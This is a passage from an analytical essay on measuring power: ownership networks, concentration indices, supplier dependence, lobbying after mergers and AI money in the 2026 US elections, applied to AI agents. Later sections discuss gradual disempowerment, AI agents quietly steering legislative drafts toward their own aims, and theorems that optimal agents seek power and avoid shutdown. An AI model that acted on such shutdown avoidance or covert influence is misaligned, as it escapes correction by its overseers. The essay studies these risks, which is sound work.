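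They found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the transnational companies' revenue. These shareholders were 0.61% of the owners and companies in the ranking, whereas it took 4.35% to account for 80% of the revenue itself. A group of 147 companies, which together had almost full control over themselves, held nearly 40% of the total control. Large companies did not necessarily have much control. Walmart, for example, was among the largest by revenue but had no network control because it owned no shares in other transnational companies.

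An investor's measured control depends on the rule used to convert shares into control. If a company has one investor with 10% and 90 others with 1% each, the large investor has no control under the majority rule. If control is proportional to shares, it has 10%. A third rule divides each investor's squared share by the sum of all the squared shares, much as in the HHI, which gives the large investor 100 / 190, or 53%. Vitali and colleagues found high concentration under all three rules, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than any one company's figure. They also acknowledged that no study had shown whether the companies in the core ever acted together.

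A later study, *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020), disputes who is at the top. It objects that the majority rule ignores votes that an owner can combine. If an investor owns 30% of a company and controls another shareholder that owns 25%, it can cast 55% of the votes, but the majority rule credits it with no control. The method can also count the same control twice, once for a company in the middle of a chain and once for the owner above it.

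Their alternative adds shareholders in random order until they have a majority, and gives control to the one whose votes complete it. If three shareholders have 40%, 30% and 30%, any two of them can form a majority, so each is equally likely to complete it and has one-third of the power. With 2016 data, this method ranked the Chinese government first. The asset manager BlackRock, which was first when only direct holdings counted, fell to 31,340th because other shareholders own BlackRock itself.

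That ranking is also hard to take at face value. Vanguard, another asset manager, came 360,167th, while the Vanguard Index Funds that own a quarter of it came sixth. Vanguard runs those funds, so it is odd to treat it as almost powerless. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2023), by the same researchers, Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, adds a measure for shareholders in the middle of an ownership chain.

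AI agents rarely own shares, but they do delegate to other agents. An analogous measure could map who can instruct, pay or shut down whom, and add up the money that each agent directs through others. A lead agent with no budget of its own might rank high because it instructs 50 agents that have budgets. Data on these permissions would come from deployers' systems, since no company register lists them. The dispute over BlackRock would also apply, because the people who can overrule the lead agent may seldom do so.

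### Hirschman's original question

The measures so far add up what an actor has. Another approach is to ask what the people and firms that deal with it would lose without it. The concentration index was originally meant for this purpose. Albert Hirschman proposed it in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to show how far a country's trade was concentrated on a few partners. A small country that sells most of its exports to one great power has to worry about displeasing that power. Orris Herfindahl proposed nearly the same index for the steel industry in 1950, and it later became a measure of competition between sellers.

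Hirschman used the index to describe the weaker party. For example, a bakery that sells half its bread to one shop and 5% to each of ten others has a customer HHI of 50² + 10 × 5², or 2,750. Its largest customer may still buy only 3% of the city's bread.

Suppose an AI agent buys 3% of the bread made by a city's 100 equally large bakeries. Its market share is the same whether it buys 3% of every bakery's output or the entire output of three bakeries. In the first case, any bakery could refuse the agent's terms and lose only 3% of its sales. In the second, the three bakeries might have to close if they refused. An agent with a small market share can therefore have a great deal of power over particular people.

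Hirschman's index still leaves out how hard it would be to replace a partner. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) include this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a powerful country threatens to cut off foreign firms unless they do as it asks. A firm gives in as long as it would lose less by obeying than by being cut off. The loss from being cut off is therefore the most the country can demand, and Clayton and colleagues measure power by it.

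### The cost of losing a supplier

That cost depends on the supplier's share of the buyer's spending and on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the quantity bought from it falls by σ% relative to the other. A high σ means the buyer can easily replace one with the other.

Suppose a buyer combines similar inputs from several suppliers, and σ is the same for every pair and greater than 1. In the standard model, the lowest cost of producing one unit is

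C = (a<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> + …)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Each p is a supplier's price, and each a reflects how useful its input is. A supplier's share of spending, s, equals its term divided by the sum of all the terms. Losing the supplier has the same effect as an infinitely high price. Because 1 − σ is negative, its term falls to zero, and the sum shrinks to (1 − s) times what it was. Raising this to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the factor by which the buyer's cost rises:

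(1 − s)<sup>−1/(σ−1)</sup>

For a supplier with a 30% share, the cost rises by 43% if σ is 2 but by only about 9% if σ is 5. So two suppliers with equal shares can differ greatly in power. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Supplier's share of spending | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 2.04 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 85% | 44 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 2.1 |

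The cost rises steeply as a supplier's share approaches 100%. At a σ of 2, an increase from 85% to 95% triples the cost but raises the supplier's contribution to an HHI by only a quarter. Clayton and colleagues point out that a buyer can therefore protect itself considerably by giving even a tenth of its business to another supplier.

They apply the idea to the United States and China, using trade data for 2019. They set σ at about 6 between foreign suppliers of goods and most services, but at only 1.78 for financial services. If a hostile country controlled half of the foreign supply in each group, losing that half would raise the cost of foreign goods by about 15% and of foreign financial services by about 140%. Most countries spend little on foreign finance, but it is still an important source of American power. Nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The full calculation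 also allows for domestic substitutes and for how much of its budget a country spends on each sector. The figures are rough because σ is hard to estimate.

### Do the small shares add up?

We can apply this formula to the actor with 3% of 200 markets. Suppose a factory needs 200 inputs in fixed proportions and spends the same on each, and σ is 2 between suppliers of any one input. If the factory buys 3% of every input from the actor, losing the actor raises its total costs by 3.1%. If it instead buys 95% of six inputs from the actor, it spends slightly less with the actor overall, but losing the actor raises its total costs by 57%.

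Averaging the shares would miss this. *International Power* (2025) measures a country's expected leverage by its share of the target's imports, averaged across sectors, with more weight on sectors where imports respond less to price. If all sectors were equally responsive, the two patterns would score almost the same, 3% and 2.85%. The average is a good approximation when all the shares are small, because the formula's cost increase is then close to s / (σ − 1), but it is a poor guide to the loss of a dominant supplier.

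So an actor with evenly spread 3% shares of many markets has little power to hurt anyone by leaving, however large its total sales are. It becomes dangerous if it is nearly the only source for a few counterparties or of a few inputs, or if it can use its combined cash from those markets against one rival. An authority screening such an actor should therefore check its largest share of any one party's business, as well as its average market share.

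### Measuring dependence on an AI agent

None of these trade economists wrote about AI agents, but their calculation can be applied to an agent if one can find s and σ for each party that deals with it. The share s comes from that party's accounts, not the agent's.

Estimating σ is harder. Small price changes show how readily buyers switch at the margin, but not whether they could cope with a complete withdrawal. The formula also assumes that other suppliers can expand at their current prices, which is reasonable if one small buyer needs a replacement but much less so if thousands need one on the same day. Outages would be informative, as would trials in which a deployer switches off an agent for a day and records the extra cost. Since Clayton and colleagues allow buyers time to rearrange their purchases, their method would understate the harm in the first few days.

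The investigator also has to specify who would withdraw, because a developer could cut off every deployer that uses its model, while an agent's own threat counts only if its deployer won't overrule it. Withdrawing may also hurt the party that withdraws. If the shop can't find another bakery, its threat to leave is less believable, which is why *International Power* also accounts for the target's ability to retaliate.

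Dependence can grow while every share stays the same. Suppose a shop owner spends 30% of the management budget on an AI agent and the rest on staff who could do its work, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 5. Losing the agent would raise the cost of managing the shop by about 9%. If the staff gradually forget how to order stock and deal with suppliers, σ might fall to 2, and losing the agent would then raise the cost by about 43%. The owner would still spend the same share of the budget on the agent, and the shop's prices would not change.

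## Can market measures detect political influence?

Firms also try to influence governments, which set the rules for markets. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales warned of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that controlled Florence. In this circle, economic power brings political power, which brings more economic power. Korinek and Vipra likewise expect whoever controls far more capable AI to gain political power too. If such a circle exists, a market measure might give early warning of political influence, even though it contains no political data.

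Competition lawyers have long disagreed about whether competition law should consider political effects. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that it should, partly because he feared that concentrated wealth would put pressure on democracy. His opponents want authorities to consider only prices, output and quality, which they can at least try to estimate. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, describe the debate as largely data-free.

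### Lobbying before and after a merger

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) add lobbying to Cournot's model. The drinks street can illustrate the result. Suppose the council might ban the café around the corner from selling cold drinks, and that buyers would then pay $1 more per can at any given quantity. The two sellers' combined profit would rise from $80 to about $109 a day, a gain of about $29. A monopolist's profit would rise from $90 to $122.50, a gain of $32.50. The two sellers gain less because they compete for the extra business, which passes some of the benefit on to buyers.

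A merger would therefore make the ban more valuable to the sellers without making them any bigger, since total sales on the street are $120 a day either way. Fixed costs strengthen the effect. If getting the ban required a lobbyist who cost $20 a day, the monopolist would pay for one, but neither seller would do so alone before the merger, because each would gain less than $15.

The model assumes all firms want the same rule. If the two sellers were lobbying against each other, perhaps over who gets the better pitch, a merger would end the contest and total lobbying might fall.

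Cowgill and colleagues combined American data on mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They grouped companies that would eventually merge and tracked each group's total spending before and after the merger, so that they would not mistake the sum of two lobbying budgets for an increase. They also controlled for the group's total revenue.

Lobbying rose by about $140,000 a year after the average merger. But companies don't merge at random. A new technology, for example, could lead a company both to merge and to lobby more. So Cowgill and colleagues also compared companies with different exposure to nationwide waves of mergers, which don't depend on any one company's political plans. Across both methods, the increase was between $140,000 and $360,000 a year, or roughly 15% to 35% of what merging firms usually spent. It was larger when the firms were big or belonged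 to the same industry.

A merger also made a company 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up its first in-house lobbying team. That is a substantial increase, given that only 8% of companies lobbied at the start of the period. Once companies had a team, they lobbied in 87% of later half-years. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the analysis this increase was not distinguishable from zero. If companies had lobbied mainly to get the merger approved, one would expect their lobbying to have increased beforehand, but there was little sign that it did.

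This is good evidence that mergers lead to more lobbying, but it doesn't show that the lobbying worked. Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya have modelled how market power and political influence reinforce each other. As Cowgill and colleagues summarise their model, the policy-maker "manages competition" to protect the dominant firm, which reduces competition and innovation. If the model is right, a high HHI can be a result of political influence as well as a cause, and a correlation between the two would not show which came first.

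### Concentrated industries compared with others

McCarty and Shahshahani tested the link across industries, using nearly a million American lobbying records from the same years. If firms that dominate an industry's sales also come to dominate its politics, industries with more concentrated sales should have more concentrated lobbying. They found no significant positive correlation, and in some versions of the test they found a significant negative one. Concentrated industries also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying.

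The two studies are compatible because Cowgill and colleagues measured how much firms lobby, whereas McCarty and Shahshahani measured how an industry's lobbying is divided. If a merger led every firm and trade association in an industry to spend 20% more on lobbying, the total would rise but each one's share would stay the same. Cowgill and colleagues did find that lobbying spending by the rest of the industry tended to increase after mergers.

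McCarty and Shahshahani also found that when a firm's revenue grows by 1%, its lobbying spending grows by less than 1%. If only size mattered, a merged firm would therefore spend slightly less than the two original firms combined. Merged firms instead spend more, which suggests that weaker competition itself increases lobbying, or that a larger firm can more easily justify the fixed cost of a lobbying team.

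Following the same firms over time is the better way to study causes, but the comparison between industries matters more for inferring political influence from an HHI. It implies that ranking industries by concentration would not identify those where a few firms dominate lobbying. *Power Law Lobbying* (Lincoln, 2020) attributes 98% of the growth in firms' lobbying to factors specific to each firm rather than to changes across its industry. An industry has only one HHI, so the HHI can account for little of that growth by itself.

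The link may be stronger where democratic institutions are weaker. Katic and Mizruchi studied 120 countries from 1988 to 2010 and found that economic concentration had a negative effect on democracy, possibly through companies' political activity. However, countries with concentrated economies also differ from others in many ways, such as their dependence on oil, and it is hard to control for all of them.

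### Share, size and influence

Market share, size and political influence are easy to confuse. A company that is the only maker of a specialised valve might sell $10 million worth a year, while a supermarket chain has 10% of a $100 billion market. The valve maker's market has an HHI of 10,000 points, while the chain adds just 100 points to the HHI of its own market, even though the chain's sales are a thousand times the valve maker's.

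*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) estimates what large American companies devote to politics by adding up campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, and the estimated value of employees' votes and of connections in government. For companies in the S&P 500 stock index, the total averaged $7 million in 2015–16, or about 0.05% of revenue. At that rate, the valve maker would devote $5,000 to politics and the supermarket chain $5 million. The real gap is probably smaller, since lobbying grows more slowly than revenue, but the HHI would still rank the two firms in the wrong order.

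The chain also employs people in hundreds of constituencies, and politicians may worry about those jobs even if the chain never hires a lobbyist. In ProMarket, McCarty and Shahshahani list this dependence on business investment and employment among the channels of influence that researchers have not yet studied systematically.

Size is an imperfect guide too. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 American firms with the highest revenue are also among the 100 that spend most on lobbying. Many very rich firms lobby little, and some firms that lobby heavily are not especially rich. Some organisations, such as the AARP, which represents older Americans, give candidates no money and rely on mobilising voters for influence.

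Spending also fails to capture influence gained through threats that are never carried out. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of a company that threatens to fund a politician's challenger. If the politician believes the threat and gives in, the company has no spending to record. Measured by spending, a company that has to carry out its threat therefore looks more powerful than one that doesn't. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the European Union, found that industry had far greater resources than civil society groups, but it cautions that resources do not show how anyone used power or whether policy changed.

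### What AI money bought in November 2026

The American elections of 3 November 2026 illustrate how loosely money and results are connected. Most of the AI money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. A network called Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, accounted for most or all of the $27.9 million on the industry's side. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that want stricter rules, including the Public First network, spent the other $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm.

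Even these sums are uncertain. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that counted $79 million. Gage puts Leading the Future's support for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, at $3.2 million based on official records and $4.8 million based on press reports.

Graham lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that the industry's groups did poorly while the pro-safety groups did very well. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future entered, and it lost all three. On the pro-safety side, all six candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together lost, as did all five targeted by Guardrails Alliance. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertising against two Republican senators, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation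 PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

The pro-safety side spent more and won, but its spending may not be the reason. Nine of the ten people those two groups targeted (one was on both lists) were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its results help to separate the effect of money from that of party. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than its money did, unless it chose much harder races for its Republicans.

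Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June, a result that the national swing to the Democrats can't explain. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Public First may still have gained an ally. A record of who won would count the race as a success for Leading the Future, although the result might have little effect on policy.

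Win rates can mislead even more than totals, because a group can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

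White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less than before, but Leading the Future still has more than $20 million. Its influence on the next Congress may depend more on whether politicians think the remaining money could defeat them than on what it has already spent.

A concentration index for AI developers would have been little help in predicting any of this. Andreessen and Horowitz are investors, so they have no developer market share. The money from OpenAI's president and from Anthropic went to opposing sides, so the two companies' combined market share would not show which policy they were likely to get. Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial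 or major factor, but voters can consider an issue important and still vote as they would have anyway.

### Advice, drafting and persuasion

All of that spending came from people and companies, but an AI agent could influence politics without donating, by doing work for officials. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) describes lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", an idea from Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff. Lobbyists supply effort and expertise, which makes it easier for a politician to work on an issue. An agent that summarises bills, drafts amendments and answers officials' questions does the same.

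Suppose 300 legislative offices each pay $20 a month for such an agent. Its developer earns $72,000 a year from them, too little to affect its share of any large market. The agent's work would not appear in lobbying records either, because the offices are customers buying software. Suppose also that the offices are drafting a law that applies to "large" AI models, and the agent tends to recommend one of two reasonable definitions of that word. If the offices follow its recommendation, the agent could determine which companies have to comply.

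This might happen because the developer wanted it, because the agent was pursuing its own aim, or because one definition was more common in its training data. In the last case, the agent would have influence without seeking power. If the offices would have chosen the same definition without the agent, it would have no influence. Other people also read a draft before it becomes law, including opponents with their own advisers and perhaps their own agents. The risk is probably greatest for technical rules that few people check, or that everyone checks with the same model.

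As with a buying agent, researchers could give randomly chosen offices a different model, or no model, and compare the drafts. More simply, they could give several models the same brief and count how often each recommends a particular definition. That would show each model's tendency, but not whether officials follow its recommendations.

Persuading voters is harder to trace. If a million people ask a free assistant about an election and its answers change one vote in 200, it has changed 5,000 votes. This effect would not appear in records of sales, donations or advertising. Nor could anyone detect it from the election result, because a shift of that size could not be separated from changes with other causes. Only an experiment that varied the assistant's answers could show it.

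### Five forms of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right. They distinguish five forms of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. The table roughly defines each form, gives an example, and shows what a market measure could detect.

| Form of power | Illustration with an AI agent | What a market measure could register |
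|---|---|---|
| Economic: over money and trade | Dictates a competitor's prices | Prices, margins and shares, if the agent sells something |
| Epistemic: over what people take to be true | Summarises a bill for officials | Sales of summaries, but not their slant |
| Narrative: over how people interpret events | Writes campaign messages | Sales of the writing service, but not its effect on voters |
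| Authoritative: over decisions that bind others | Rejects a claim for benefits | The supplier's share of government contracts, but not how often officials overrule the agent |
| Physical: over objects and places | Runs an electrical grid | Sales of the control system, but not what it could shut down |

Market measures are designed for only the first form, and even then they can miss an agent that only buys. For the other four forms, they measure at most how much of a service someone sells.

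Replacing sales with a more suitable unit would help with some of these, as it did for companies that track people online. If one system decides 80% of a country's benefit claims, that share is informative even if the government paid almost nothing for the system, because a rejected claimant can't apply elsewhere. A similar share of bill summaries would be less informative, since officials can read the bill or ask someone else.

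Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead count an AI system as an actor if others must adapt to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. This criterion is closer to dependence than to market share, and it applies to free and public services as well as to products for sale. But it doesn't settle whether the power belongs to the system or to a deployer that can replace it.

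A change in market structure can therefore be a reason to look for political influence, but it can't show how much there is. If two large companies in the same industry merged, an analyst would have good reason to expect more lobbying and could check the public records over the following years. The same would be true if AI agents ran both companies. But a small market share doesn't rule out political influence, since the agent that drafts laws for 300 offices brings in only $72,000 a year.

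## Which other measures could fill the gaps?

Measuring this kind of influence requires data other than sales figures. One proposal is to track how much work and decision-making people have handed over to AI in general.

### How much have people handed over?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power and every system followed its instructions. They argue that economies serve people fairly well because economies depend on people's spending and labour. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, much less money would flow to workers, and firms and governments would have less reason to care what workers want.

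For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Their cultural indicators include the share of popular content that AI creates. In politics, they would track AI's role in making policy, and use the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They also suggest monitoring AI's part in lobbying, where economic power can turn into political power.

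AI's share of GDP is hard to define because it depends on which income one attributes to AI. Suppose a firm generates $100 of income, of which $60 goes to staff and $40 to the owners. It replaces half its staff with AI agents that cost $5. Staff now receive $30, the AI developer $5 and the owners $65. AI's share is 5% if one counts what the developer receives, but 30% if one counts the wages the agents replaced. If competition between developers then halves the price of the agents, the first figure falls to 2.5%, even though the agents do the same work.

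National statistics don't yet provide either figure. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that national accounts leave out some of AI's contribution. It proposes an index that combines surveys with usage data from AI providers, followed by supplementary accounts that identify AI-related capital and services separately. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) relies on existing public statistics on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots and energy demand. These figures describe how widely firms use AI, but not which decisions they let it make.

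Some narrower indicators are easier to calculate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests dividing a company's spending on computing for research by its total research spending, and rates this as highly feasible because companies already keep such accounts. The share should rise as AI takes over researchers' work, but it would also rise if a company kept all its researchers and trained a larger model. A broader version would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This comes closer to measuring independence but is much harder to calculate.

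Unsupervised spending should appear in deployers' payment records, but it is hard to decide what counts as supervision. A manager who approves 500 orders a day with a single click formally supervises all of them. A deployer could test how closely the manager checks them by adding 20 obviously bad orders and counting how many the manager rejects. Records of major decisions have the same weakness. Humans formally decided on Luna's first dismissal, so a count based on signatures would attribute it to them even if they always followed Luna's recommendations. Small decisions can matter too. No single order in the freight simulation was a major corporate decision, but together the agents' orders overwhelmed one trucking firm.

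A percentage can also fail to show when humans lose the ability to make decisions without AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making, and it models decisions in terms of coalitions. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. If AI agents hold two seats (40%), the three humans can still decide anything they agree on. If the agents hold three seats (60%), the humans can't decide anything without an agent's vote.

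*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, offers some direct evidence of influence over individuals that prices would not show. It found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word, and cases where users treated the AI as an authority. In data from users' feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, for reasons that remain unclear. The study doesn't measure how much control AI has over an economy.

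These indicators also can't show which AI agent has the power, or whether the agents share an aim. Kulveit and colleagues would worry in either case, because people would be losing influence as a group. But an authority trying to restrain a particular agent would need data on that agent's relations with others.

### Power between two actors

The AI Power Disparity Index, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, describes such relations. For each pair of actors, it would record what lets actor A influence actor B. The table illustrates this with an AI company that wants a university to study a particular topic.

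| Part of the description | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Money and computing power |
| Means | How A uses them | A research grant |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | The choice of research topic |
| Degree | How much A changes the probability of an action | From 20% to 70% |
| Cost to A | What the attempt costs A | $1 million |
| Cost to B | What B's response costs B | Dropping another project, or losing the grant |

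This description separates having resources from using them successfully. Two companies might each have $1 billion, but one might be unable to change anyone's behaviour with it. The description also covers threats that nobody carries out, which don't appear in spending records.

The last row needs more care because Kim and colleagues define B's cost as the cost of complying in their text, but as the cost of refusing in a diagram. A's power increases as the cost of complying falls and as the cost of refusing rises, so confusing the two would reverse the meaning of a high figure. Both costs are needed because B will give in if complying costs less than refusing, as with the bakery that bought three services from one actor.

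Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among human actors, so their index is not designed to treat AI agents as actors. They deliberately study the people and organisations that shape algorithms rather than the power of the algorithms themselves. They start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. If a large developer took business from a hundred start-ups, power would shift within the technology sector, but the sector's measured power over the other groups might stay the same.

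An analyst could extend the method by letting A be an AI agent, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Four groups form 12 pairs, counting each direction separately, and 100 agents would form 9,900. The analyst would have to select the pairs that matter, perhaps starting with people who would lose a lot if an agent withdrew. The definition also refers to an actor's wants and intentions, so the analyst would have to decide whether the agent was pursuing its own aim or its deployer's.

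Nobody has yet collected the data. Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to disagree with an executive. However, experts can agree and still be wrong, especially about degree, which depends on what B would have done without A. Some indicators will also be crude. Kim and colleagues mention counting press releases to measure influence over the political agenda, but concede that the count captures only part of it.

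### A dashboard for AI markets

Better data exist for the markets in which developers sell AI. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard of six indices to show how strong a leading firm's position is today and whether it is likely to last. The table pairs each index with a figure that could help estimate it and a possible equivalent for AI agents, neither of which comes from Aoki.

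| Index | Example for AI developers | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | HHI for language-model services | Its prices compared with the competitive benchmark |
| Entry and scaling | Number of developers | How soon another agent could take over its work |
| Innovation | How long a model remains the best at its price | How long the agent outperforms newer ones |
| Market mobility | Changes in the leaders' shares | How often the leading agent changes |
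| Switching | Share of customers who change provider in a year | Share of deployers who replace the agent in a year |
| Access to strategic inputs | Share of AI chips from one supplier | Whether rival agents can get computing power, stock and payment accounts |

Competition has increased according to the first index. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the HHI for language-model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 points over three years.

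Corporate spending on language models shows why the other indices are useful. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,693 points in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. The three companies' combined contribution to the HHI therefore hardly changed, even though OpenAI lost almost half its share and Anthropic replaced it as the market leader.

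Only 11% of the teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* explains that companies usually add a developer rather than replace one. Mobility can therefore be high even when few customers switch. A developer whose share is falling may still have customers who would find it hard to leave.

Switching looks much easier on OpenRouter, a marketplace that, like Vercel's gateway, probably attracts customers who like to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%, though the two percentages cover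 slightly different sets of models. Total use of the four developers' models on OpenRouter also kept rising, so most of their lost share came from growth in the use of other models rather than from customers leaving.

The dashboard covers only competition between sellers, but it could still show how easily people could replace an agent. The easier an agent is to replace, the less it can do with any influence it has. Measures of switching and entry matter more for this purpose than the HHI.

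### Combining the scores

Aoki would give the six indices weights that differ across technologies and over time. That is reasonable, since access to chips may matter most in one market and switching in another. But the choice of weights can change who looks more powerful.

Suppose actor A scores 80 out of 100 on economic power and 20 on political power, while actor B scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, B leads 55 to 50. With weights of 0.7 for economic power and 0.3 for political power, A leads 62 to 49. A overtakes B once the economic weight exceeds about 0.56, and nothing in the data shows whether the right weight is above or below that.

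Fixing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking also depends on how each score is scaled. Suppose a third actor appears with twice B's political power, and the analyst resets the political scale so that the newcomer scores 100. B's political score falls from 70 to 50 and A's from 20 to about 14. With equal weights, A now leads B 47 to 45, although neither has changed.

A total can also miss the conversion of one kind of power into another. If A gave up 20 points of economic power to gain 20 points of political power, its equally weighted total would stay at 50. Kulveit and colleagues want to detect this kind of change.

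Kim and colleagues keep the dimensions separate for two reasons. Power is a relation, so they consider it futile to look for one absolute number that covers a company's power over governments, universities and individuals alike. The dimensions may also have no common unit, since there is no obvious rate at which a larger budget makes up for a narrower scope.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless see a strong practical case for an index. The Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, helped policy-makers look beyond income, and the HHI is influential largely because it is a single figure that people can compare. A list of 72 entries for four groups would attract much less notice. They would therefore publish an overall profile of each actor, the figures for each pair and a written report.

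That is a sensible compromise, provided the publisher also shows how far the ranking depends on the weights. If actor C scored 85 and 75, it would rank ahead of both A and B whatever the weights, and a single ranking would do no harm. But the order of A and B depends on which kind of power one cares about. When weights change from year to year, as Aoki proposes, the publisher should also calculate the new total with the old weights, so that readers can tell whether the market has changed or only the formula.

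### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power mathematically, in a way that applies directly to AI agents. They imagine an agent that moves between situations, called states, and receives a reward in each. A goal is a list of the rewards for every state. An agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals:

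power = (1 − γ) / γ × average of (V − R)

V is the highest total reward the agent could get under a given goal, and R is the reward for the state it is already in, which it can no longer change. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of one random reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 0.67, the average of the higher of two random rewards. If it can stay in only one and must leave the other after each visit, its power is about 0.59 when it starts in the state where it can stay and γ is 0.9.

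If an agent can choose among n states, all within one step, its power is n / (n + 1). If each state stands for a deal with a different supplier, losing one of two suppliers reduces the agent's power from 0.67 to 0.5, while losing one of ten reduces it only from 0.91 to 0.90. The measure thus falls when an agent loses options, even if no price changes.

The result depends on how the analyst lists the options. If ten suppliers sell identical flour on identical terms, they should be equally useful for every goal, and the agent's power is 0.5. An analyst who treats them as ten unrelated options will report 0.91.

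It also depends on which goals the analyst includes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only goal considered is to be shut down, the shutdown state gives an agent the most power. Choosing the goals raises the weighting problem again. If A can achieve 80 on economic goals and 20 on political ones, its average is 62 when 70% of the goals are economic and 50 when half are.

Turner and colleagues don't have to choose weights when the options in one state include a copy of all the options in another. The first state then offers at least as much power as the second for most ways of assigning rewards to states. This resembles the case of actor C, which was ahead on both scores. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent best serves most goals by keeping its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*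 (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to many agents that don't choose perfectly.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that power-seeking theorems give little support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. An agent that values keeping its options open might not value this enough to harm anyone. Counting possible goals also ignores that designers choose goals deliberately. A person who meets an old lady could help, insult, rob or murder her, but the number of bad options doesn't make a decent person likely to take one.

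Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, or it wouldn't, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

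Most of these objections concern what agents will do, so the definition can still measure what an agent could do. But Dreamland is still a problem, because an agent trapped there would have a high score and no influence over anyone. As Thorstad points out, being well placed to achieve one's own goals is different from having power over people. To measure power over people, a researcher could apply the formula to the people around an agent and calculate how much less they could achieve if the agent opposed them.

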